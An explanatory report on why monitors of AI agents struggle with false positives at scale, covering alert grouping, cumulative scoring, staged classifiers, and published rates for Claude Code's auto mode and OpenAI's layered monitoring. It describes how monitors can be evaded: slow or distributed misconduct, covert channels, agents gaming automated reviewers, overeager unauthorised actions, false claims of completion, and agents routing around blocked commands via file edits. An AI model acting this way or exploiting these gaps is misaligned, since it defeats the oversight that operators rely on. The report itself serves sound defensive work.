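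He then wrote filters for the causes he had found at four of the systems. On average, one month's filters removed 70% of the next month's alarms, but new causes could make them nearly useless. At one company, a temporary network fault set off 1.4 million alarms in April, and the filters from March removed almost none of them. An update to a widely used model would probably cause similar problems for filters on agents' flags.

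Software could group flags on agents by the rule that fired, the tool, the kind of file and the model version. *Carbon Filter* (2024) groups security alerts by the command that triggered them. It keeps the groups uniform enough that a large one can serve as a baseline of expected behaviour. It compares each new alert with the centre of each group instead of with every past alert, so the work stays manageable as alerts accumulate.

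Consider a company with 10 million agents, a hundredth of the number in the worked example. Its monitor raises about 1 million false flags a day and 90 true ones. Suppose software sorts them into 200 groups of about 5,000, and reviewers read 20 flags from each group before settling it. They read 4,000 flags instead of 1 million. If the 90 true flags are scattered among the innocent ones, though, each has only a 0.4% chance of being read. On about 70% of days the reviewers would find none of them, and they would dismiss every group. The monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, but the company would find out about fewer than one in 200. (Reading the flags in a group selectively could improve these odds.)

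If the 90 true flags instead came from one bad habit that many copies shared, they might form their own group, which a reviewer would notice almost immediately. Julisch found something like this in the April log, where one group of 861 alarms seemed to come from a covert communication channel. Grouping therefore helps reviewers find misconduct that many agents commit in the same way, but they can easily miss a rare case that resembles an innocent habit. For example, the software can tell whether the coding agent used live customer records or a practice database only if it also records which database each password opens. Adding such details makes the groups purer but gives reviewers more of them to settle.

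Another drawback of a filter is that it keeps dismissing flags after the review that justified it. Julisch argued that careful filters have only a small risk of discarding real attacks, but also that nobody can generally be certain what caused a given alarm. Removing the cause of the false alarms is safer where possible. For instance, a developer could give the coding agent its database credentials at the start so that it never has to search for them.

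### Waiting for more evidence

A company can also wait to act until an agent's record contains more than one suspicious action. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, proposed waiting as an answer to the base-rate problem. They calculated an optimal rule for how long to wait before acting on a signal. Because the rule is often difficult to apply, they also designed a simpler one that takes less of the future into account. In simulations, the simpler rule did better than several common policies, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals.

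Even an m-strike policy would cut the number of false reviews enormously in the worked example, if the errors were independent:

| Flags in a day before a review | Innocent agents reviewed each day | Chance of review after 1 harmful action | Chance of review after 5 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 4.6 million | 8.5% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 150,000 | 0.4% | 99% |
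| 4 | 3,600 | 0.01% | 93% |

The policy misses almost every agent that does harm only once, and persistent agents take an average of 3.3 harmful actions by the time three have been flagged, assuming 90% sensitivity. That may be acceptable for reading files without permission but not for deleting them. The low counts of innocent agents reaching three flags also assume that false alarms are independent. If a harmless habit triggers the monitor three times a day, every copy of the agent with that habit reaches three flags every day. Counting only flags with different causes would help.

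A cumulative score uses the evidence more fully. After each action, the monitor multiplies the agent's score by

P(result | misbehaving agent) / P(result | innocent agent),

where the result is either a flag or no flag. A flag raises the score and an unflagged action lowers it a little. If the probabilities are right, an innocent agent's score has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however many actions the agent takes. With a threshold of 1,000, the worked example would have at most 1 million falsely flagged agents over their whole period of operation, compared with 95 million in a single day.

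The cost is again delay. The average wait is roughly ln(1,000)/*D* actions, where *D* is the average amount by which a misbehaving agent's action raises the logarithm of the score. With the worked example's monitor, and assuming the company knows what share of a misbehaving agent's actions to expect to be harmful, the waits are:

| Share of the agent's actions that are harmful | Average wait | Harmful actions by then |
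|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 52 actions (half a day) | about 3 |
| 1 in 200 | 1,400 actions (two weeks) | about 7 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 78,000 actions (over two years) | about 39 |

Sadhuka and colleagues use a score of this kind and learn the probabilities from labelled examples of successful and failed tasks. A developer doing the same for misconduct would have far fewer real examples.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured the delay on records of real chats. His monitors looked for groups of accounts that were jointly collecting a model's answers to train a copy of it. When one monitor made a fresh decision every week, the median first alarm came in week 1, but about a quarter of the runs without such a group also produced an alarm within 16 weeks. The at-least-once formula gives roughly the same fraction for a weekly false-alarm rate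 of just under 2%. With a cumulative test designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, the median first alarm came in week 3.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

Another method starts from the share of flags that a company will allow to be false. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the false discovery rate, so a rate of 10% means an average precision of 90%. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard procedure for keeping this rate at or below a target *q*. It gives each of *m* actions a p-value, the probability that an innocent action would score at least as high. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is no more than *kq*/*m*, and flags the first *k* actions.

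In the worked example, with *q* = 50% and *m* = 100 billion, the procedure would flag 18,000 actions if the 18,000th-smallest p-value were no more than 9 in 100 million, which is the false-positive rate that 50% precision requires. Finding the threshold this way doesn't require knowing the base rate, but it doesn't make the monitor better at telling harmful actions from innocent ones. If few of the harmful actions have p-values that small, the procedure will flag very little. It also needs all the p-values before it can start, so a company that runs it once a day may learn of misconduct a day late.

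With online versions, the monitor decides whether to flag each action as it arrives. In the family of methods that Rebjock and colleagues review, the monitor starts with an error budget, uses some of it on every test, and regains some whenever it raises a flag. If flags are rare, the budget runs down and the threshold becomes so strict that the monitor may never flag anything again, which researchers call "alpha-death". This is a serious risk when there are ten million innocent actions between one harmful action and the next. Rebjock and colleagues avoid it by gradually discounting old decisions, which keeps the threshold from tightening beyond a fixed limit, but the guarantee then applies mainly to recent flags. *e-GAI* (2025) is a later method in the same family.

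Dependence is a problem here too, because the basic online guarantees assume that the p-values of innocent cases are independent. Rebjock and colleagues relax this assumption only for tests that are close together in the sequence, so their result doesn't obviously cover a behavior that millions of copies of a model share all day.

### Misconduct spread over time or across agents

Slow misconduct is hard to detect with any of these methods. Monash computer scientist Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that current systems are likely to miss persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to trigger an alarm. An agent might also gain access to tools one at a time until it does far more than anyone approved, without any single step looking wrong. Grouping alerts may not help either, because, as *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* (2021) points out, a long and stealthy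 attack may leave alerts too far apart to form a group.

Misconduct can also be divided among so many agents that each one's score stays low. Arora said that none of the roughly 700 agents in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face looked suspicious individually. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes dedicated overseers that would check a group's prices, bids or resource use for suspiciously stable patterns, and its messages for hidden signals.

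Khilar's experiment gives some idea of what group-level monitoring can achieve. Each week his monitors found the group of accounts whose questions were most unusual when taken together, and compared it with the most unusual groups from past weeks. To test them, he planted 50 accounts that each sent about as many questions as an ordinary user. In 17 weeks of data he had set aside, the three main versions caught the simplest kind of copying in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in just under 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that judged one account at a time had caught almost none of it.

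That false-alarm rate is per week for a population of at most a few hundred accounts. A billion agents would form 4 million populations of 250, so a 2% rate would mean 80,000 false alarms a week. This is far fewer than 95 million a day, but each alarm would concern a whole population, and the monitor looks for only one kind of misconduct. Larger populations would mean fewer tests, but Khilar found no version of the monitor that both kept to its false-alarm rate and caught much when the planted accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total.

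Harmless groups also coordinate. A customer who used ten accounts to test the model on a standard set of mathematics questions set off the monitors about as often as the copying did. A reviewer would have to find out what the group was doing and why. This is harder when the agents belong to different companies because, as Arora noted, no single company can see the whole chain of activity.

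## How low a monitor's false-positive rate can be shown to be

The monitor in the worked example would need a false-positive rate of about 9 in 100 million for half of its flags to be correct. Researchers who test monitors for AI systems report false-positive rates from zero to more than 90%. The rates of zero come from tests too small to distinguish 9 in 100 million from 1 in 1,000.

### False-positive rates on benchmarks

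*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors. Each monitor read a task and a response, sometimes with the reasoning behind it, and decided whether the response contained misconduct. The benchmark pairs each of 1,505 bad responses with an innocent response to the same task. The tasks involve answering questions, writing code and reasoning. Some of the bad responses break a safety rule or exceed the model's permissions, for example by helping with a harmful request. Others are sycophantic, meaning the model abandons a correct answer because the prompt suggests a wrong one. The rest are "specification gaming", where the model exploits a loophole in how its work will be judged, for example by slipping instructions to an automated reviewer into its notes.

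The study's miss rate is one minus the sensitivity, and its "false alarm rate" is the false-positive rate. Yang and colleagues give both for four of the models under three kinds of prompt:

| Monitor | Direct question: missed / false alarms | Must quote evidence: missed / false alarms | Sees labelled examples: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
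| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

Requiring the monitor to quote evidence lowered every model's miss rate but raised the false alarm rate of three of the four by 12 to 22 percentage points, much as lowering the threshold would. When asked the direct question, all four models flagged bad responses only about twice as often as innocent ones, so a flag from one of them roughly doubles the odds of misconduct, compared with a 900-fold increase in the worked example.

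These rates probably exaggerate the problem for everyday work. The innocent responses answer the same harmful or tempting prompts as the bad ones, whereas most of what an agent does, such as listing files, looks nothing like misconduct. Yang and colleagues also tested mostly cheap models, and newer ones may do better. On the other hand, they kept a case as specification gaming only if two reviewers agreed on the label, so the benchmark leaves out cases that people find hard to label.

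Training improved a monitor mainly on the kind of misconduct it had trained on. Qwen3-8B originally flagged 40% of secure code samples and missed 15% of insecure ones. After training on such samples, it flagged 3% of the secure ones and missed 0.3% of the insecure ones. But it missed 90% of specification gaming in coding tasks, up from 43% before training.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), from the University of Oxford, tests monitors on whole trajectories. Its dataset has about 6,200 transcripts of simulated agents facing two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful project into requests that look harmless separately. In a prompt injection attack, a tool returns text, such as an email, that contains an attacker's instructions, and the agent follows them. The paper compares 17 monitor configurations, which differ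 in how much of the transcript they read and what they judge, and reports the recall (another name for sensitivity) of each at a false-positive rate of no more than 10%.

The best all-round configuration used the language model Gemma 4 to read everything so far and judge the agent's latest action. It caught 94% of the decomposition attacks and 99.7% of the injections. A similar monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation caught 96% of the decomposition attacks, but on injections no threshold brought its false-positive rate below 63%. Even the best configuration raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm in only 43% of decomposition attacks, and most of its other first flags came too early.

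Many papers summarise a monitor's performance with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Pramod and colleagues rejected this score because benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of misconduct than real traffic, which inflates precision. Their main decomposition set is about half harmful, so a monitor with 94% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has a precision of 90% and an F1 score of 0.92. At the worked example's base rate, the same monitor would have a precision of about one in a million and an F1 score of 0.000002.

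The same caution applies to any precision figure from a benchmark. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. When it flags the most suspicious 10% of trajectories, it finds 72% of these false claims and half of its flags are correct, so about 7% of the trajectories contain a false claim. If only one in 10 million did, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 750,000 would be correct.

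The Oxford limit of 10% represents the share of innocent trajectories that a company can reasonably stop or review. If each of a billion agents produced one trajectory a day, 10% would be 100 million false flags a day, about as many as in the worked example. If 10,000 of the agents did something harmful, then at 94% recall about one in 10,600 flagged agents would be a real case. Pramod and colleagues mention earlier research that allowed reviewers to audit 2% of trajectories, which would still be 20 million a day.

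### Rates on live traffic

Monitors on real traffic flag much less, and the lowest published rates seem to be Anthropic's. Its constitutional classifiers are filters meant to detect attempts to get information from a model about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a "shadow" deployment of a new version on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The system recorded what it would have refused but didn't refuse it. The new version flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Another version, which cost about eight times as much to run, flagged 0.036%.

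Both figures count every query that the classifier would have refused, including any that were dangerous, so they are upper limits on the false-positive rate, which could be much lower. They also concern chatbot queries and one narrow group of subjects, while a monitor for agents has to judge commands, files and messages for many kinds of misconduct.

It is hard to tell how much the rate has improved since the first version. Anthropic's announcement of that version, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000. The increase wasn't statistically significant. A system of the same design built by Cunningham and colleagues refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Much of the apparent drop from 0.38% to 0.05% may therefore come from differences in calibration or measurement.

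Anthropic's online agent monitor, which blocked one decision in 47,000 in August 2026, comes closest to what the worked example needs, but its rate is still more than 200 times too high:

| Published rate | What it is a share of | Multiple of 9 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (GPT-4o-mini in AutoMonitor-Bench) | Innocent responses | 3.6 million |
| 10% (limit in the Oxford benchmark) | Innocent trajectories | 1.1 million |
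| 0.05% (new constitutional classifiers) | All chatbot queries | 5,600 |
| 0.036% (costlier version) | All chatbot queries | 4,000 |
| 0.002% (Anthropic's online agent monitor) | All agent decisions | 240 |

Low rates like these also depend on a narrow policy. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the company released Claude Fable 5 with a rule that sent requests on any topic related to biology or cybersecurity to an older model, and planned to reduce false positives later. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the share of test prompts sent to the older model varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. A flag on a harmless biology question is correct under such a rule, but it is a false alarm if the aim is to find people trying to make a weapon.

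### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a monitor reads *n* innocent actions and flags none of them. With a false-positive rate of *f* and independent errors, the probability of such a clean result is again (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *f* is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. (The 3.6% given earlier for Mohammadi's 100 clean runs is slightly higher than 3/100 because it is the top of a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% above it.)

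In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) test C-Trace, a monitor that checks whether an agent handles personal data according to rules taken from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. C-Trace raised no false alarms on 50 benign dialogues for each of four agents, which handled shopping, air travel, healthcare and banking. With 50 dialogues, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 3/50, or 6%, so the result for any one agent can't rule out that C-Trace wrongly interferes with about one dialogue in 17. It also raised no false alarms on 50 harder benign dialogues per agent, in which customers volunteered sensitive details. Pooling all 400 dialogues would lower the bound to 0.75%, though only for traffic with the same mix of dialogues.

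The rates that the worked example demands need far larger tests:

| False-positive rate | Precision in the worked example | Innocent actions needed with no false flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.009% | 3,000 |
| 9 in 1 million | 1% | 340,000 |
| 8 in 10 million | 10% | 3.7 million |
| 9 in 100 million | 50% | 33 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 90% | 300 million |

AutoMonitor-Bench has 1,505 innocent responses, so even a monitor that flagged none of them couldn't be shown to have a false-positive rate below 0.2%. The Oxford benchmark has about 525 innocent trajectories for testing decomposition monitors, which puts the same limit at 0.6%.

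A monitor also has to be better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A monitor with a true rate of exactly 9 in 100 million would get through 33 million actions without a false flag only 5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1 in 100 million would do so about 72% of the time. A single false flag raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 53 million actions instead of 33 million.

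A large company could collect that much data. Anthropic's online monitor analysed roughly 33 million decisions on an average day in August 2026. Reviewers could concentrate on the flags, because nearly every unflagged action is harmless, but a single wrong verdict could then change the test's result. At the worked example's base rate, 33 million actions include about three harmful ones. If a reviewer dismisses one correct flag as a false alarm, a perfect monitor fails the test, and if a reviewer mistakes one false alarm for misconduct, a monitor that should have failed may pass.

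Correlated errors are a more serious obstacle. By a standard approximation, *n* actions whose errors have a correlation *ρ* provide only as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent actions, which never exceeds 1/*ρ*. If *ρ* were one in a million, even an endless test with no false positives would count as only a million independent actions. The upper bound on the false-positive rate would then be about 3 in a million, over 30 times too high for 50% precision. Testing over many models, tasks and months would help by making the errors less correlated.

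Researchers have had similar trouble measuring rare misses. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) used classifiers to screen a language model's text for injuries, and estimated a failure rate of 2.2 in 100,000 for the final classifier. The paper warned that its error bars were probably too narrow because the test data contained so few misses.

### Why the true rate changes

The rule of three applies only to the kind of traffic in the test. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) studied fifteen detectors that look for injected instructions in what an agent's tools return. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker present, so every flag was a false positive. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of the AgentDojo outputs and 67% of the τ-bench outputs.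 Another, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had changed.

One of the best detectors, from Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs. By the rule of three, its true false-positive rate could still have been as high as 0.9%, and it flagged 0.7% of outputs on τ-bench. Liu found that detectors with relatively few false positives on one agent benchmark tended to have relatively few on the other. Testing on an agent's own tool outputs is therefore much more informative than testing on web pages. But a detector's rate could still differ a lot between the two benchmarks. The detector Prismor had a rate of 6.5% on AgentDojo and 46% on τ-bench.

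Even within one subject, the false-positive rate can depend on how advanced the questions are. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version of Anthropic's filters, reports a rate of 1.5% on one set of chemistry questions and 26% on a harder set. Larger classifiers generally did better, so the researchers thought the high rate was mostly due to the classifier's limited capability.

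Developers can also test a monitor on the wrong innocent cases. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory. The study's first version measured false positives only on sessions where someone had planted such information but the attack had failed. A follow-up used ordinary sessions, in which agents based on 13 models looked up facts in memory and emailed their team. The detector flagged about 41% of these sessions because it reacted whenever an agent consulted its memory before sending a message, which is normal for an assistant.

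A monitor's false-positive rate also depends on which flags count as false. Pramod and colleagues created transcripts in which the agent refuses a harmful request just when it would otherwise have started doing harm. With most of the language models they tried, monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals. The researchers count these flags as false because the agent did nothing wrong. A company that wants to know which users make harmful requests would count them as correct, which would give the same monitor a much lower false-positive rate.

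Clear definitions don't remove all disagreement. When different AI models marked where the harm began in 40 of the Oxford transcripts, they picked the same message in only 67.5% of them. Kahani and colleagues gave an AI judge the text of the GDPR and compared its verdicts on 251 violations with their own automatic check. The results matched in 99% of the cases where an agent collected too much data, but in only 71% of those about consent, where it was often debatable whether the agent needed consent.

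Disagreements on this scale far exceed the rates in question. Suppose a company's policy is unclear about one innocent-looking action in 10,000, and the monitor flags all of those. Depending on how reviewers read the policy, these flags add anything from zero to 1 in 10,000 to the false-positive rate, and a bigger test wouldn't narrow that range. The upper figure is over 1,000 times the target of 9 in 100 million.

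Finally, many monitors give scores that are too coarse to reach a very low false-positive rate. The monitors in the Oxford study rate suspicion from 1 to 10, and averaging five whole-number ratings allows only 46 scores. If 5% of innocent trajectories get a 10, every threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least 5%. This is why one of the monitors couldn't get its false-positive rate below 63% on injections. To reach 50% precision in the worked example, a monitor could give its top score to no more than 9 in 100 million innocent actions.

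### Whether exact rules escape the limit

A monitor can check some rules without judging how suspicious an action looks. C-Trace allows an agent to send a marketing email only if the log already contains the customer's consent to marketing. Kahani and colleagues wrote their rules in three formal systems, and all three gave the same verdict on every one of hundreds of recorded dialogues. If the log is accurate and the code is correct, a check of such a rule never flags an action that complies with it. A company can establish this by inspecting the code and the log, without collecting 33 million clean actions.

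The limit applies again wherever the check depends on interpreting text. C-Trace identifies the kinds of personal data in a message by matching patterns. In a test that deliberately added wrong data categories at a rate of 10%, the false-positive rate rose from zero to 16% for the shopping agent, 8% for the airline agent and 2% for the medical agent. It stayed at zero for the banking agent, which is allowed to handle most of those categories.

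An exact rule can still be a poor definition of misconduct. For comparison, Kahani and colleagues tested a simple filter that blocks every tool call involving payment details, a date of birth, an identity number or health data. It interfered with 98% of the benign banking dialogues, because a bank has to check its customers' identity. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks on agents but raised an alarm on 29.3% of benign runs.

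Many of the rules people write for agents have no exact check already available. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules in coding agents' instruction files with the agents' built-in controls. Under a strict standard, 4.4% of the rules had a matching control. An automatic classifier with a looser standard found a match for 16.6%. Companies can also write their own checks, so the share of rules that can be checked exactly could be higher than either figure.

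Exact checks work best when the misconduct is a specific act that the log records, such as connecting to a forbidden server, spending more than a fixed amount or deleting a protected file. For example, a company could forbid the coding agent with the February bug from connecting to the live customer database. Giving the agent no access to that database would be better still, and the check would then flag only failed attempts to connect.

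Such a rule is much harder to write for an agent that misleads its user, treats one client worse than another or produces code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Every step might use only permitted tools and files, so a person or a monitor has to judge what the steps add up to. Current monitors can be very bad at this. When asked directly, the four models in the table above raised false alarms on 47% to 65% of the innocent examples in AutoMonitor-Bench's specification-gaming pairs.

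## Screening flags in stages before a person sees them

For half the flags in the worked example to be correct, a monitor needs a false-positive rate of about 9 in 100 million, and no published test shows a single monitor achieving that. Several monitors in a row might come close. The first must use little compute because it checks every action, and it must be sensitive because the actions it misses normally never reach the later stages. Slower, more accurate monitors then check its flags, and human reviewers receive only the flags that every stage keeps.

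### The arithmetic of staged screening

The first monitor in the worked example raises 9,000 true flags and about 100 million false ones a day. Suppose two more stages check them, and each keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false flags that reach it:

| After stage | Real cases left | False flags left | Precision | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 100 million | 0.009% | 90% |
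| 2 | 8,100 | 1 million | 0.8% | 81% |
| 3 | 7,290 | 10,000 | 42% | 73% |

Reviewers would receive about 17,000 alerts a day instead of 100 million flags. But the later stages would discard 1,710 real cases that the first monitor had flagged, in addition to the 1,000 it missed.

For a chain of *k* stages,

overall sensitivity = *s*₁*s*₂…*s*ₖ and overall false-positive rate = *f*₁*f*₂…*f*ₖ,

where *s*ᵢ and *f*ᵢ are the shares of real cases and innocent actions that stage *i* keeps, out of those that reach it. Each stage multiplies the odds of misconduct by *s*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ. Here the factors are 900, 90 and 90, which together turn odds of 1 to 10 million into about 0.73 to 1, or a precision of 42%.

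A fourth stage of the same quality would raise precision to 98%, but it isn't obviously worth adding. It would spare reviewers 9,900 false alerts but miss another 729 real cases, which is about 14 fewer investigations for each additional case missed. At the invented price of $10 per review, the fourth stage saves money only if a harmful action does less than about $136 of damage. A company whose reviewers can already get through the queue should probably stop at three stages.

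Making the first monitor more sensitive can also add a lot of work. Suppose a lower threshold let it catch 99% of harmful actions but raised its false-positive rate to 1%. After the same two later stages, 8,019 real cases and 100,000 false alerts would remain. The company would catch 729 more harmful actions but have to investigate 90,000 more false alerts.

### False flags that deceive every stage

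These figures assume that a false flag that gets past one stage is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If 1% of the original false flags looked enough like misconduct to pass every stage, and the stages filtered the other 99% as before, about 1 million false alerts would reach the reviewers and precision would fall from 42% to 0.7%.

Even a much smaller share of such cases makes a large difference:

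| Share of original false flags that deceive every stage | False alerts left after three stages | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 42% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 110,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.01 million | 0.7% |

Adding more stages doesn't help once these shared errors cause nearly all the remaining false alerts. In the last row, a fourth stage would remove a tenth of the real cases but fewer than 10,000 of the million false alerts, so precision would fall slightly.

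A company could easily miss the problem if it tested each stage separately. On the original false flags, each later stage would keep about 2%, made up of the 1% that get past every stage and 1% of the rest. Multiplying the two rates, the company would expect 40,000 false alerts, but it would get 25 times as many. Running the stages in sequence would reveal the error, because the second stage would cut 100 million false flags to 2 million but the third would only halve what was left. The useful measurement is therefore how many false flags each stage discards out of those that reach it.

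Stages often make the same errors because they read the same log. If the log doesn't show which database the coding agent's password opens, a more capable model reading that log can't determine this either. A stage that looks up the database's address can identify which one it is.

Shared misses, by contrast, reduce the number of real cases a chain loses, because a mistaken dismissal at any stage loses the case. If the only real cases the later stages would dismiss were ones the first monitor had already missed, they would keep all 9,000 of its true flags, and overall sensitivity would stay at 90%.

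### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Its "auto mode" leaves most of those decisions to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules first let through edits to files inside the project and actions that can't change anything, such as searching files. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

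In the first stage, the classifier answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, a second stage reads the same input and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured false positives on its employees' real tool calls. It measured misses on real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and on synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders:

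| | Innocent actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage thus kept about 89% of the real overeager actions that reached it, almost the same as a later stage in the worked example, but it kept about 5% of the false flags, compared with 1% in the example. With both stages, a block multiplies the odds that an action was overeager by about 200, so half of the blocks would be correct if one action in 200 were overeager. Anthropic collected the 52 cases separately from the 10,000 tool calls, so its figures can't be used to estimate how common overeager actions are.

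The miss rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. A rate of 17% is nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 misses, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The second stage can only clear actions that the first one blocked, so misses certainly rose, but the size of the rise depends on five or six cases. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because an employee had refused each of the 52 or someone had flagged it afterwards. The false-positive rate is more certain, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5% if the errors were independent.

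In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed the problems it caused elsewhere.

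A blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. Claude Code involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If errors are independent, an innocent agent would accumulate 20 false blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average.

Both stages read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and removes tool outputs because an attacker might have hidden instructions in them. As a result, neither stage can check whether the agent looked up or made up the number of a job it is about to cancel. But when Anthropic put the explanations and tool outputs back in, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions.

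### An independent test of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk unclear. The tasks were to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services and delete old build files. The researchers compared auto mode's decisions on 253 actions with a reference verdict on whether each action was authorised.

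Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%), partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When an agent couldn't find the command-line tool it expected, it often got the same result by editing a file. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode caught 27 unauthorised actions and missed 115, and that it blocked 22 authorised actions and allowed 89. Combined with the published rates, these counts imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier and that the classifier wrongly allowed the other 64.

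The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did judge. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload, and don't think the two contradict each other. That seems right, because most real tool calls aren't borderline. But a high proportion of the flags that survive a first stage are borderline, so a later stage's accuracy on ordinary traffic may not predict its accuracy on those flags well. The errors also fit Anthropic's diagnosis. According to Machine Heart, moving a task from a low-risk to a high-risk setting raised the false-positive rate from 9.2% to 34.8%. The classifier seems to have responded more to how dangerous an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it.

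Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. It made the change after a test, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. (In a separate study with human testers, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands.) Anthropic didn't publish a new false-positive rate with these results, so some of the improvement may come from stricter blocking. Still, more reasoning couldn't have shown the classifier whether a repository was public, and this matters because sending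 code to a private repository is routine, while sending the same code to a public one may be a leak.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's monitoring system gives each later stage more evidence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four layers. They look for behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deception or unauthorised access. The accounts in NDTV Profit and Diario TI (2026) explain what each layer reads:

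| Layer | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activations | Flags anything that might be a problem and accepts many false alarms |
| 1: model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and cheating on evaluations |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's whole history | Reconstructs what happened, and can run code in a sandbox to check evidence |
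| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents | Compares them with the transcript and decides whether to alert a person |

Layer 3 covers only sensitive work, such as training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. For other work, the investigator in Layer 2 can alert people directly. Layer 3 probably does the most to correct shared errors, because a network log can show where an agent connected, regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

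NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends its most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic straight to Layer 1, without using the probes. For the rest, it sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes didn't flag, because it is still finding out whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. Such a sample can also help a company estimate how much misconduct its first stage misses.

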